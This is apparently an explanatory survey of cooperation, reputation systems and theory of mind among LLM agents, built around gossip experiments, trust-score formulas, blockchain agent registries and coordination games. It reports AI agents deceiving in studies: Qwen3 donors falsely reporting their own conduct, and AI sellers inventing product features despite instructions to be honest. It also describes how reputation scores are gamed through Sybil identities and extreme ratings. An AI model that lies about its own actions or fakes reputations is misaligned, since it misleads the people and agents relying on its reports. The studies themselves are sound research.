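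Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played three games. In the first, two agents each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could keep or break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

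| Version | First game | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four points to what agents achieved by remembering their own encounters. The agents could meet the same partners again and drop the bad ones, so direct reciprocity probably accounted for much of their performance. The gossip was also a poor source of warnings, since about 90% of it in the energy game was positive.

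Some of the twenty agents had instructions to value the good of the group, and others to look after themselves. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet therefore depends on altruists that the researchers put there. The objection has some merit, because altruists can help first when selfish agents would not risk it. But it does not explain the gap between 93% and 9%, because the agents without RepuNet had the same kinds of preferences. RepuNet leaves open whether a wholly selfish group would ever start to cooperate.

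### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues tried to answer this with ALIGN, a system in which every agent has instructions to maximise only its own points. Nine agents, all copies of one model, played the donation game for 36 rounds with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Each pair met once, so no agent could repay a favour directly. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and posted a message about the donor in a log that every agent could read.

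The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The agents' instructions described the game as endless in every column of figures except the fourth. The standard version of ALIGN also included a hint about how to reason through such a game, and the third column gives the results without it. In the last column, donors could add a true or false report about their own conduct.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no hint | Gossip, known last round | Gossip and self-reports |
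|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 46% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 98% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 58% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 91% | 0% | 71% |

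Gossip raised cooperation in every model, from an average of about 6% to 86%. Some of the smaller differences between columns may be due to chance, because the standard errors reach 24 points.

The messages also isolated cheats. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped, the others helped it less as bad reports about it built up. With most models, the honest agents earned more than a pair of cheats that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

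Gossip did not help in every case. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek Reasoner, but only from 0% to 13% with GPT-4o mini. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

Free text works better in large part because agents already agree on what praise and criticism mean. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, average cooperation fell to 43%. Telling all the agents that 1 meant approval brought it back up to 77%. A reputation system therefore needs an agreed meaning for its ratings to work.

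### Doubts about ALIGN

ALIGN has no altruists, but its prompts help the agents in other ways. The recipient's prompt invites it to "track the past behavior of your current donor to judge their trustworthiness", although Zhu and colleagues say that the stated goal does not tell agents to keep track of reputations. The donor's prompt warns that the recipient will publish a permanent message about it, while in the version without gossip, the prompt tells the donor that nobody else will find out. The comparison between the two versions therefore partly measures how well models respond to being told what gossip does, as well as the effect of gossip itself.

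The hint about game theory matters less. Average cooperation was 86% with it and 83% without it. Kimi-K2's cooperation seems to have depended on it, though. In a second game, where both partners chose at the same time, its cooperation rate fell from 70% to 14% without the hint.

Training is harder to rule out as a cause of the cooperation. The donation game is a textbook example, and models' training data includes a great deal of writing about reputation and punishment. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation may partly come from this. The RepuNet researchers instructed some agents to be generous, whereas the models in ALIGN may already have been somewhat generous. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time when nobody would find out, and in the second game it cooperated 91% of the time without gossip.

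The setting is also less decentralised than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for giving agents central access to records of other agents' behaviour, but ALIGN's agents all read one complete log. One real difference is that the agents write the entries themselves. But every recipient must report and every donor can read every report, so reputations are nearly public, as in the older theory. ALIGN does not test whether agents' opinions of one another would diverge if they heard different gossip, as they did in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

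Honesty may be the weakest point. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, a recipient reports truthfully because its own income doesn't depend on what it writes, but this also means it has no incentive to tell the truth. In one message, a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had just helped it. When donors could report on themselves, average cooperation fell to 58%. Qwen3 donors never helped in that test, and told the truth about their own conduct only 36% of the time. One of them reasoned that conflicting reports would leave others unsure whom to believe.

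### Learning to protect a reputation

ALIGN's agents reason in words about the value of a good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network, not an LLM, to learn this value from its rewards. This is hard because a gift today changes what one peer reports, which changes how others treat the giver, which in turn affects those others' reputations. Any reward arrives only later, when it is hard to trace to the original gift.

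The method first uses observations of the other agents to build a mathematical model of each one's rules for helping and reporting. It then links these models to calculate how a small change in the learner's own rules would affect its total reward.

In a simplified case, gifts and reputations both run from 0 to 1 and only the latest report counts. If the learner gives 0.1 more, it loses 0.1 points when *c* = 1, and the recipient's report improves by 0.08. The next donor gives half a unit more for each unit of reputation, so the learner receives an extra 0.04 units, worth 0.2 points when *b* = 5. The learner therefore gains overall. In general, giving more benefits the learner if the response of reports to gifts (0.8 here) times the response of gifts to reputation (0.5) exceeds *c*/*b*, so this product replaces the earlier *q*. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect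 reciprocity* similarly finds that cooperation needs a larger ratio of benefit to cost when reputations respond weakly to conduct, or help responds weakly to reputation.

In the main test, the learner had two partners. One never helped, and the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner learned whom to help and whom to praise, and earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced. Two standard training methods, which learn from rewards without tracing how reputation affects help, ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

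When each pair could meet only once, the learner's earnings fell to 79%. It still chose carefully whom to help, but its reports no longer depended on what the other agent had done. ALIGN's proof has the same gap, because an agent can benefit from the good reputation it earns by helping but gains little or nothing from gossiping honestly about strangers.

The learner also joined partners who followed fixed rules, and one of them was already willing to help. Lin and colleagues describe their method as learning the best response to an established population. That is useful to a newcomer in a working network but, like RepuNet, it leaves open how cooperation starts in a selfish group.

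### Which models cooperate

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, helped 96% of the time in a game with a known last round. DeepSeek Reasoner, a reasoning model, increased its cooperation rate from 0% to 80% to 100% as the researchers raised γ from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. The theoretical threshold for cooperation is γ = 0.2.

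There were exceptions to this division, however. DeepSeek's chat version also refused to help without gossip and in the game with a known end, while Kimi-K2, which the paper counts as a reasoning model, still helped 52% of the time when γ was 0.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of exactly how current ones behave. But if stronger models do follow their incentives more closely, a network cannot rely on them to help unless its reputation system gives them an incentive to.

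The main risk for the ten report-writers is the deadline, because every agent knows the project will end then. If their reputations matter only within this project, a strategic agent has little reason to check a peer's figures on the final day, and if its peers expect that, they have less reason to help the day before. The owners can avoid this by keeping the record after the report goes out, so the agents' next partners can read it.

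## How reputation scores are computed, faked and defended

The next agents to work with the report-writers will probably look for a score rather than read every old message about them. A program can compute this score from the same reports in several ways, and some methods produce scores that are much easier to fake than others.

### From reports to a score

The beta score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, needs only two counts. An agent with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones scores

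(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The score is the estimated chance that the agent will behave well next time, assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any reports came in. A newcomer scores 1/2. One good report raises that to 2/3, and eight raise it to 9/10, so a long perfect record scores higher than a short one.

The beta score reacts slowly when an agent's behavior changes. An agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones scores 0.99. If it then cheats ten partners in a row, it still scores 99/110 = 0.90, the same as an honest agent with eight good reports.

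The formula also counts every report equally, whoever wrote it. A cheating agent with ten bad reports and no good ones scores 0.08. If its owner creates 90 more identities and each posts one good report about it, the score rises to 91/102 = 0.89. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence or praise itself.

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It weights each agent's reports about its peers by that agent's own trust score. Every agent divides one unit of trust among the peers that have served it well. An agent's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it. Because the scores depend on one another, a program can start with equal scores and recalculate them until they stop changing.

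Suppose Ana's agent splits its trust equally between Ben's agent and Chloe's. Ben's agent gives all its trust to Chloe's, and Chloe's gives all its trust to Ana's. The scores settle at 0.4 for Ana's agent, 0.2 for Ben's and 0.4 for Chloe's. Ben's agent receives half of Ana's 0.4, and Chloe's receives the other half plus all of Ben's 0.2.

Suppose Dana creates a group of fake agents that trust only one another. After one of them does a good job, Chloe's agent moves a tenth of its trust to it. Trust enters the group and never leaves, so after enough rounds the fakes hold all of it. To limit this, EigenTrust sends part of the trust back, in every round, to a few agents that everyone will trust, which somebody has to choose in advance. If a fifth goes back to Ana's agent each time, the fakes end up with 12% of the total, however many of them there are.

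Flow-based trust measures how far one particular agent can trust a stranger, so an agent's score depends on who is asking. Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's with up to $10 and Chloe's with up to $6. Ana's agent has never dealt with Emil's, which Ben's trusts with up to $4 and Chloe's with up to $9. A path can carry only as much as its weakest link, so the path through Ben's agent carries $4 and the path through Chloe's carries $6. Together, they let Ana's agent trust Emil's with up to $10. If Emil adds a thousand fake agents that vouch for his own, the total is still $10, because every path from Ana's agent still has to cross the same links.

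### Copying the whole network

The beta score is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of reports. If the agents swapped names, each would keep its score. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks.

To see why, suppose Dana copies the whole network. She creates ten fake agents, one for each report-writer, and has them post the same praise and criticism of one another that the real ten posted. Because both groups have the same pattern of reports, a formula that ignores names must give Dana's copy of the best-rated agent the same score as the original.

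A designer can make new accounts harder to create. Traupman mentions systems that require a heavy computation or a CAPTCHA for each one. But CAPTCHAs are designed to keep software out, so they are poorly suited to a network of AI agents.

The alternative is to treat some identities differently from the start. Flow-based trust begins with the agent asking for the score, and EigenTrust begins with agents chosen in advance. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric scores resist Sybils, and sets stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another.

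### Why newcomers have to pay

When new identities are easy to create, an agent can also escape a bad record by dropping its name and rejoining as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing. For example, an agent with a beta score of 0.1 can return with a score of 0.5.

In the donation game from the last section, a donor gives up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. If agents help strangers and new names are free, an agent can refuse to help, change its name and receive help again. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, it earns 5 points, while an honest agent earns 4. Cheating loses this advantage only if taking a new name means losing at least 1 point, either through a fee or because strangers get less help.

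In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that if agents can change names and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers are treated poorly until they earn a good reputation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. An entry fee would let peers trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out honest agents that expect to earn little.

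### Building a good name to cash it in

An agent can also behave well for months, attract valuable work and then steal it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) compares what such an agent can gain from one theft with what it would earn by staying honest.

Let *v* be the value of the trade an agent handles each week, *f* the share it keeps as a fee and *θ* the share it could steal. Income in any week counts *β* times as much as the same income a week earlier, where *β* is less than 1. Staying honest is then worth *fv* + *βfv* + *β*²*fv* + …, which adds up to *fv*/(1 − *β*). An agent that steals gets *θv* at once, pays *κ* for a new identity and starts again with a smaller trade, *v*₀. If reputations change so slowly that it never rebuilds its business, honesty pays when

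*fv*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *θv* − *κ* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*).

An agent that handles $1,000 of trade a week might earn 6% of it honestly, or steal 70% and start again under a new identity, which costs $50 and attracts $10 of trade a week. If the weekly discount factor *β* is 0.95, honesty is worth $60/0.05 = $1,200 and theft about $661, so the agent stays honest. It gains more by stealing if *β* is 0.9, because honesty is then worth only $600 and theft about $655.

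With the same *β* of 0.9, a smaller agent that handles $100 a week would stay honest, because honesty is worth $60 to it and theft about $25. Theft becomes worth more than honesty above about $446 a week. Beyond that point, a better reputation makes the agent more likely to steal because it brings in more trade. This can happen whenever *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), which means that the agent can steal more from one week's trade than it would ever earn in fees by handling the same trade every week. An agent that could rebuild its business under a new name would have even more reason to steal.

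A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can make honesty worth more than theft. Suppose the $1,000 agent must deposit $100, and tying up that money costs it $3 a week. Honesty is now worth $570 and theft about $555. However, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit makes honest agents work less hard, because each extra customer ties up more of their money. In their model, effort also falls as an agent's score rises, because the agent has less to gain from further praise.

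In their simulations, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again under a new name than when it could keep its old name with a lower rating. A ban therefore deters cheating more than a bad review does, because a cheat that keeps its account also keeps most of its good record.

### What an agent's name stands for

People faked reviews and changed names long before there were AI agents, but software makes both much easier. A program can create thousands of agents and write a different review for each. An owner can copy an agent exactly, producing two agents with the same skills but different records. The owner can also keep an agent's name and replace the model behind it, so a cheap model may receive work because of a better model's record. Even after an honest upgrade, the score is still based on the previous system's work.

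Resetting the score to zero after every upgrade would punish owners for improving their agents. Peers could instead record the model with each review and give less weight to reviews of earlier versions. But they usually can't see which model is answering them, so they would have to rely on the owner to report it.

A single reputation score also doesn't show what an agent is good at. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, compare an agent that succeeded in 92% of 500 debugging jobs, according to automated tests, with one that succeeded in 85% of 30 security audits, according to expert reviewers. An overall score favours the debugger, even when the next job is a security audit. They propose a separate record for each type of task, with more weight on stricter checks, and either higher deposits or low-risk trial tasks for newcomers. They have not yet tested the design.

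### The agent registries

On 29 January 2026, a public reputation system for AI agents went live on the Ethereum blockchain. It follows the ERC-8004 standard, which defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but was not yet in use by mid-May.

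These identities are not very persistent. Each one is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can change the file linked to it at any time. Because feedback is attached to the agent's number, a buyer gets the seller's reputation along with the token.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June 2026, covers all agent registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

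The reputation registry accepts almost any number as a rating. Some reviewers rated agents from 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary is a plain average of these numbers. An attacker can move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ* by entering a single rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

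Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but not slower ones. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five new ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. The typical agent in the study needed only one, which cost a fraction of a cent on two of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
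| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry's only built-in defence stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round it by opening another account. The researchers therefore flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a company may fund accounts for many customers. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, giving long lists of agents the same few scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all the feedback, an average of 387 pieces each.

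Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviewers raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Very little of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of it came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, about 94% of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind that x402, the agents' payment protocol, normally uses. The typical agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score.

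The standard warns against averaging everybody's feedback. It leaves the filtering of unreliable reviewers to other services, most of which do not exist yet. The study did not measure whether the fake scores cost anyone money.

### Ranking sellers by who pays them

Payments cost more to fake than reviews, at least when the money goes to somebody else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied flow-based trust to 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total. The system starts with the sellers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers that use the same sellers, and looks at where else those buyers spend money.

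Suppose Ana's agent has paid an old data seller $4. Ben's agent has paid the old seller and a new seller $8 each, and Chloe's agent has paid them $1 each. Under strict flow, the new seller scores 4 because Ana's agent has paid only $4. Ramji and colleagues prefer amplified flow, which doubles this limit because two buyers connect the old seller to the new one, so the new seller scores 8.

An attacker can create any number of buyers and have them pay its own seller, because the money stays in its accounts. But those buyers don't raise the seller's score until they have also paid sellers that Ana's agent uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays those sellers *m* dollars cannot score above *m*, however many identities it creates.

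They tested the rankings on 813 buyers that later paid a seller for the first time. The table shows how often each method ranked that seller first, out of an average of about 380 candidates, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank its own seller first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking by | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
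| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of buyers that share a seller with the asker | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting the buyers that share a seller. Strict flow predicted them poorly because it gave many sellers the same score. Taking first place under amplified flow cost $8,259, which is 23 times as much as under counting and a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent altogether. But an attacker could still target particular buyers. Reaching first place for the biggest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

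It is less clear that the ranking identifies good sellers, because the test measured which sellers buyers chose next, not whether they were satisfied. The buyers may also not be independent of the sellers. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base were fictitious or stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Anduin's data exclude payments from an account to itself but not payments between two accounts with the same owner, so some of the ranking's accuracy may come from predicting those payments.

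The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a seller that works honestly for months and then uses its reputation to cheat. And a new buyer gets no ratings until it has paid someone.

### Limiting the total loss

Another gap in flow-based scores is that they limit each stranger separately. Emil's thousand fake agents could all connect through the same links, and each could score $10 with Ana's agent. If Ana's agent paid them all, it could lose $10,000.

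*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) closes this gap by reserving trust whenever an agent spends money. A payment goes through only if some set of paths has enough unused trust to cover it, and that trust stays reserved until the buyer reports on the service. Suppose Ana's agent pays Emil's agent $4 along the path through Ben's agent. If Ana's agent reports good service, the path gets its $4 of trust back and Ana's agent gains a direct $4 link to Emil's agent. If it reports bad service, the path permanently loses that trust. If it reports neutrally or misses the deadline, the trust returns but no new link forms.

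The total amount at risk therefore depends on the links between honest agents and the attacker's group. With two links worth $10 each, honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk at one time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. Under two simpler rules, which allowed payments in proportion to the number or value of good reports, it grew 10,000-fold. These results mostly confirm the mathematics, since the researchers designed the simpler rules to reward every extra identity.

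In AgentValve, a new seller can join by paying a nonrefundable fee in return for an equal amount of trust. This is the newcomer's cost that Friedman and Resnick described. An attacker that wants $100 of trust for its fakes has to pay $100. The trust comes from a few agents that the designers assume to be honest, so AgentValve, like EigenTrust, depends on somebody's choice of whom to trust first.

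Dishonest buyers can also do harm by paying honest sellers and then reporting bad service, which destroys trust along the whole path. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of paths. If no path has more than ten links, each dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust between them.

However, many honest payments fail under AgentValve. On a network of 1,055 accounts built from real Ethereum transactions, it let through half of the test payments under its loosest limits. Another 44% were impossible under any limits because there was too little trust between the two agents. On a much denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, it let every test payment through. Processing a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. For now, AgentValve therefore makes sense for larger purchases or on a cheaper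 blockchain.

Its limit also caps losses only at any one moment, not over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust returns and the seller can cheat again.

### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

Some frauds are hard for buyers to notice, such as a false claim that a jacket is made of organic cotton. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated market where AI sellers wrote their own product listings. Even when told to be honest, sellers under competitive pressure made up between 63% and 80% of the features they added.

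The researchers designed a penalty, CARP, that uses only buyers' complaints. Each round, a seller with reputation *r*, from 0 to 1, and complaint rate *D* loses

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

from its reputation. The threshold *τ* forgives the complaints that satisfied buyers make by mistake, and *c* sets the overall severity. The term *λr* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less often about the same lie.

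In the tests, *τ* was about 0.075 and *λ* about 3.6. A seller loses nothing if 5% of its buyers complain. If 20% complain, the excess is 0.125, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.575*c* and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.35*c*.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta score and 91% under a flat penalty. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested. The threshold seems hard to exploit, at least for these models. When the researchers told sellers to lie just enough to stay under it, the sellers lied too much, inventing 47% to 77% of the features they added, and lost their good ratings.

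But the penalty alone hardly changed what sellers wrote. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, the researchers also gave them a note to reconsider what they had changed. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of made-up features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A dishonest owner could leave the note out. Bad ratings would still drive buyers away from that owner's agent, but only until the agent changed its name, which the simulated sellers could not do.

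CARP also needs a platform to collect complaints and set ratings. Agents in a peer-to-peer network would instead have to agree on a shared list of complaints, which a rival could fill with false ones. The model doesn't cover this attack, because false complaints occur in it only as random mistakes.

### Names that are hard to replace

Most of these defences would be stronger if an owner could not easily give an agent a new identity. The agents on the July message board adopted digital signatures, but these don't prevent identity changes, because anyone can make a new key in a moment.

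Peers could attach the record to the owner instead of the agent. A bad report would then follow every agent the owner runs, even under a new name or model. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a version of this for ERC-8004, with a limit on each owner's total influence and a ban on reviews from any account funded from the same source as the agent's owner. For owners who want to stay anonymous, Friedman and Resnick suggested names that are free but irreplaceable. A trusted body would issue each person a single name, using encryption so that nobody could link the name to the person. That body would be a small overseer, though it wouldn't decide who works with whom. A lasting name shows only whose record it is, so peers would still need honest reports about the work.

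The ten report-writers have an easier problem because their owners know one another. They can keep one record for each owner, note which model did each job, and accept reviews only from agents that worked on the same project. If Dana's agent makes up figures, Dana gains nothing by sending a new agent to the next project. A stranger who wants to join can put down a deposit or start with a short chapter that the others can check.

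## How one agent models what another believes and will do

A reputation record can show Chloe's agent that Ben's agent usually does good work, but not what Ben's agent knows this morning or which chapter it will edit next. To work that out, Chloe's agent needs theory of mind (ToM), the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and will do. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Applied to software, it describes what a program can do and doesn't imply that the program is conscious.

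### A false belief

Psychologists test for theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A person or program that knows the bag contains popcorn passes the test by saying that the finder expects chocolate.

The same thing can happen in the report-writers' folder. Suppose Ben's agent saves a table of prices under "Costs" and stops running for the night. Chloe's agent then moves the table to "Appendix" and saves an older table under "Costs". Because Ben's agent did not see the move, it will look under "Costs" in the morning and copy the wrong prices. Chloe's agent has no reason to expect this if it keeps track only of where the files are, but it can send a warning if it also keeps track of what Ben's agent has seen.

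If Ben's agent had seen the table move, a warning would only have taken up space in its context window. The files are in the same places either way, so the right action depends on what Ben's agent believes.

Beliefs about beliefs matter too. Suppose Ben's agent has been away and finds no messages in the morning. If it believes Chloe's agent knew it was away, it can take the silence as a sign that nothing important has changed. It can't conclude this if it believes Chloe's agent thought it was watching, because Chloe's agent may then have seen no need to report a change.

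### Orders of theory of mind

The order of an agent's theory of mind is how deeply it reasons about what another agent believes and will do. Suppose one agent has to write the summary and another has to write chapter three. The work goes well if one starts and the other waits, but so far both have waited.

An order-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning. It sees that the partner waited and expects it to wait again, so it starts. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order-0, so it expects the partner to start, and it waits. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order-1, so it expects the partner to wait, and it starts.

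Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the orders recursively. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) be the long-run value to the team if, in situation *s*, the agent takes action *a* and its partner takes action *b*. An order-0 agent picks whatever action looks best in situation *s*, without predicting *b*. An agent of any higher order *k* first works out *b*ₖ₋₁, the action that a partner of order *k* − 1 would take. It then picks

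*a*ₖ = the action *a* that maximises *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*ₖ₋₁).

To find *b*ₖ₋₁, the agent must simulate a partner that is simulating an agent of order *k* − 2, and so on down to order 0.

### Probabilities over the world and over the partner

This definition gives the agent a single prediction, but the agent is often unsure what its partner knows. To handle this uncertainty, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005).

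An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to possible models of its partner, which describe the partner's beliefs and goals.

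Chloe's agent knows that the price table has moved from "Costs" to "Appendix", but not whether Ben's agent saw the move. It might give a probability of 0.9 to Ben's agent thinking the table is still under "Costs", and 0.1 to it knowing about the move. If a warning costs one cent and a chapter with the wrong prices costs $2 to fix, the warning avoids an expected $1.80 in repairs.

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about *S*, the set of possible states of the world. A level-*l* agent has beliefs about *S* × *M*ₗ₋₁, the set of all combinations of a state and a level-(*l* − 1) model of the partner. Each of those models includes the partner's own probabilities.

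To update its beliefs, the agent goes through the possible models of its partner. For each one, it works out what the partner would have done, how this would have changed the world, and what the partner would then have seen and concluded. It gives more weight to the combinations that best fit its own observations.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Each of two agents can open a door or listen for growls, which are sometimes misleading. When either agent opens a door, the tiger may switch doors. An agent also listens for the creak of a door opening, which would make the growls it heard earlier out of date. To judge whether a faint creak was real, it has to estimate what its partner has heard and whether that would lead the partner to open a door.

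### Why the recursion has to stop

Without a limit, Ana's agent would have beliefs about Ben's agent's beliefs about Ana's agent's beliefs, and so on forever, and a program could never finish working them out. Such a belief would also contain a description of itself, which can lead to contradictions. The usual solution is to fix a level at which agents stop modelling each other. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) calls this limited version the computable counterpart of the general one.

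Even the limited version requires a lot of computation. If an agent considers *M* models of its partner at each level, solving a level-*l* problem means solving about *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, there are 10 to solve at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, partly because studies suggest that people rarely reason about one another beyond that order.

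### Inferring a goal from a move

Researchers often test teamwork with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. If both fetch a dish, one of them has wasted the trip.

Suppose the onions are at the west end of the kitchen and the dishes at the east end. The partner is standing in the middle, so the agent gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It assumes that a cook steps towards its goal 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. The partner then steps west. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it wants onions is

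(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the partner takes another step west, the agent repeats the calculation with 0.8 as the starting probability and gets 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. It can now fetch a dish with little risk of duplicating the partner's work. If the partner then steps back east, the probability returns to 0.8.

The result depends on how purposeful the agent thinks its partner is. If it assumes that cooks step towards their goal only 55% of the time, the first step west raises the probability that the partner's goal lies to the west from 0.5 to 0.55.

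### Why two equally deep reasoners collide

Mu and colleagues turned the problem of starting or waiting into a game. In each round, two agents, both running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, choose A or B without communicating. Each earns 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A game lasts 15 rounds, for a maximum of 75 points each, and begins as if the two had just made the same choice.

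The table gives averages over 30 games. In the first version, agents see only their partner's last choice. In the second, they see how often the partner has chosen each letter. The last column shows how many steps a pair took to make and deliver soup in Overcooked, counting failures as 100 steps.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice visible | Points, totals visible | Overcooked steps |
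|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 49–51 |

Pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one earned full marks in both versions and finished the soup in about half the time. Ranges in the table cover both ways of assigning the two agents to the two positions.

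Each agent assumes that its partner reasons one step less deeply. When both reason at the same depth, or order, both make the same mistake. After a failed round, two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch letters, so both stay and fail again. Two order-0 agents both switch, so they choose the same letter again. Mu and colleagues compare this to two drivers on a narrow road who swerve to the same side to avoid each other.

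An order-2 agent fails with an order-0 partner for a different reason. It expects its partner to stay, so it switches, but the order-0 agent switches too. By the same logic, an order-3 agent would stay and so would succeed with an order-0 partner. The agents succeed in this game when they do opposite things, and being exactly one order apart is only one way to achieve that.

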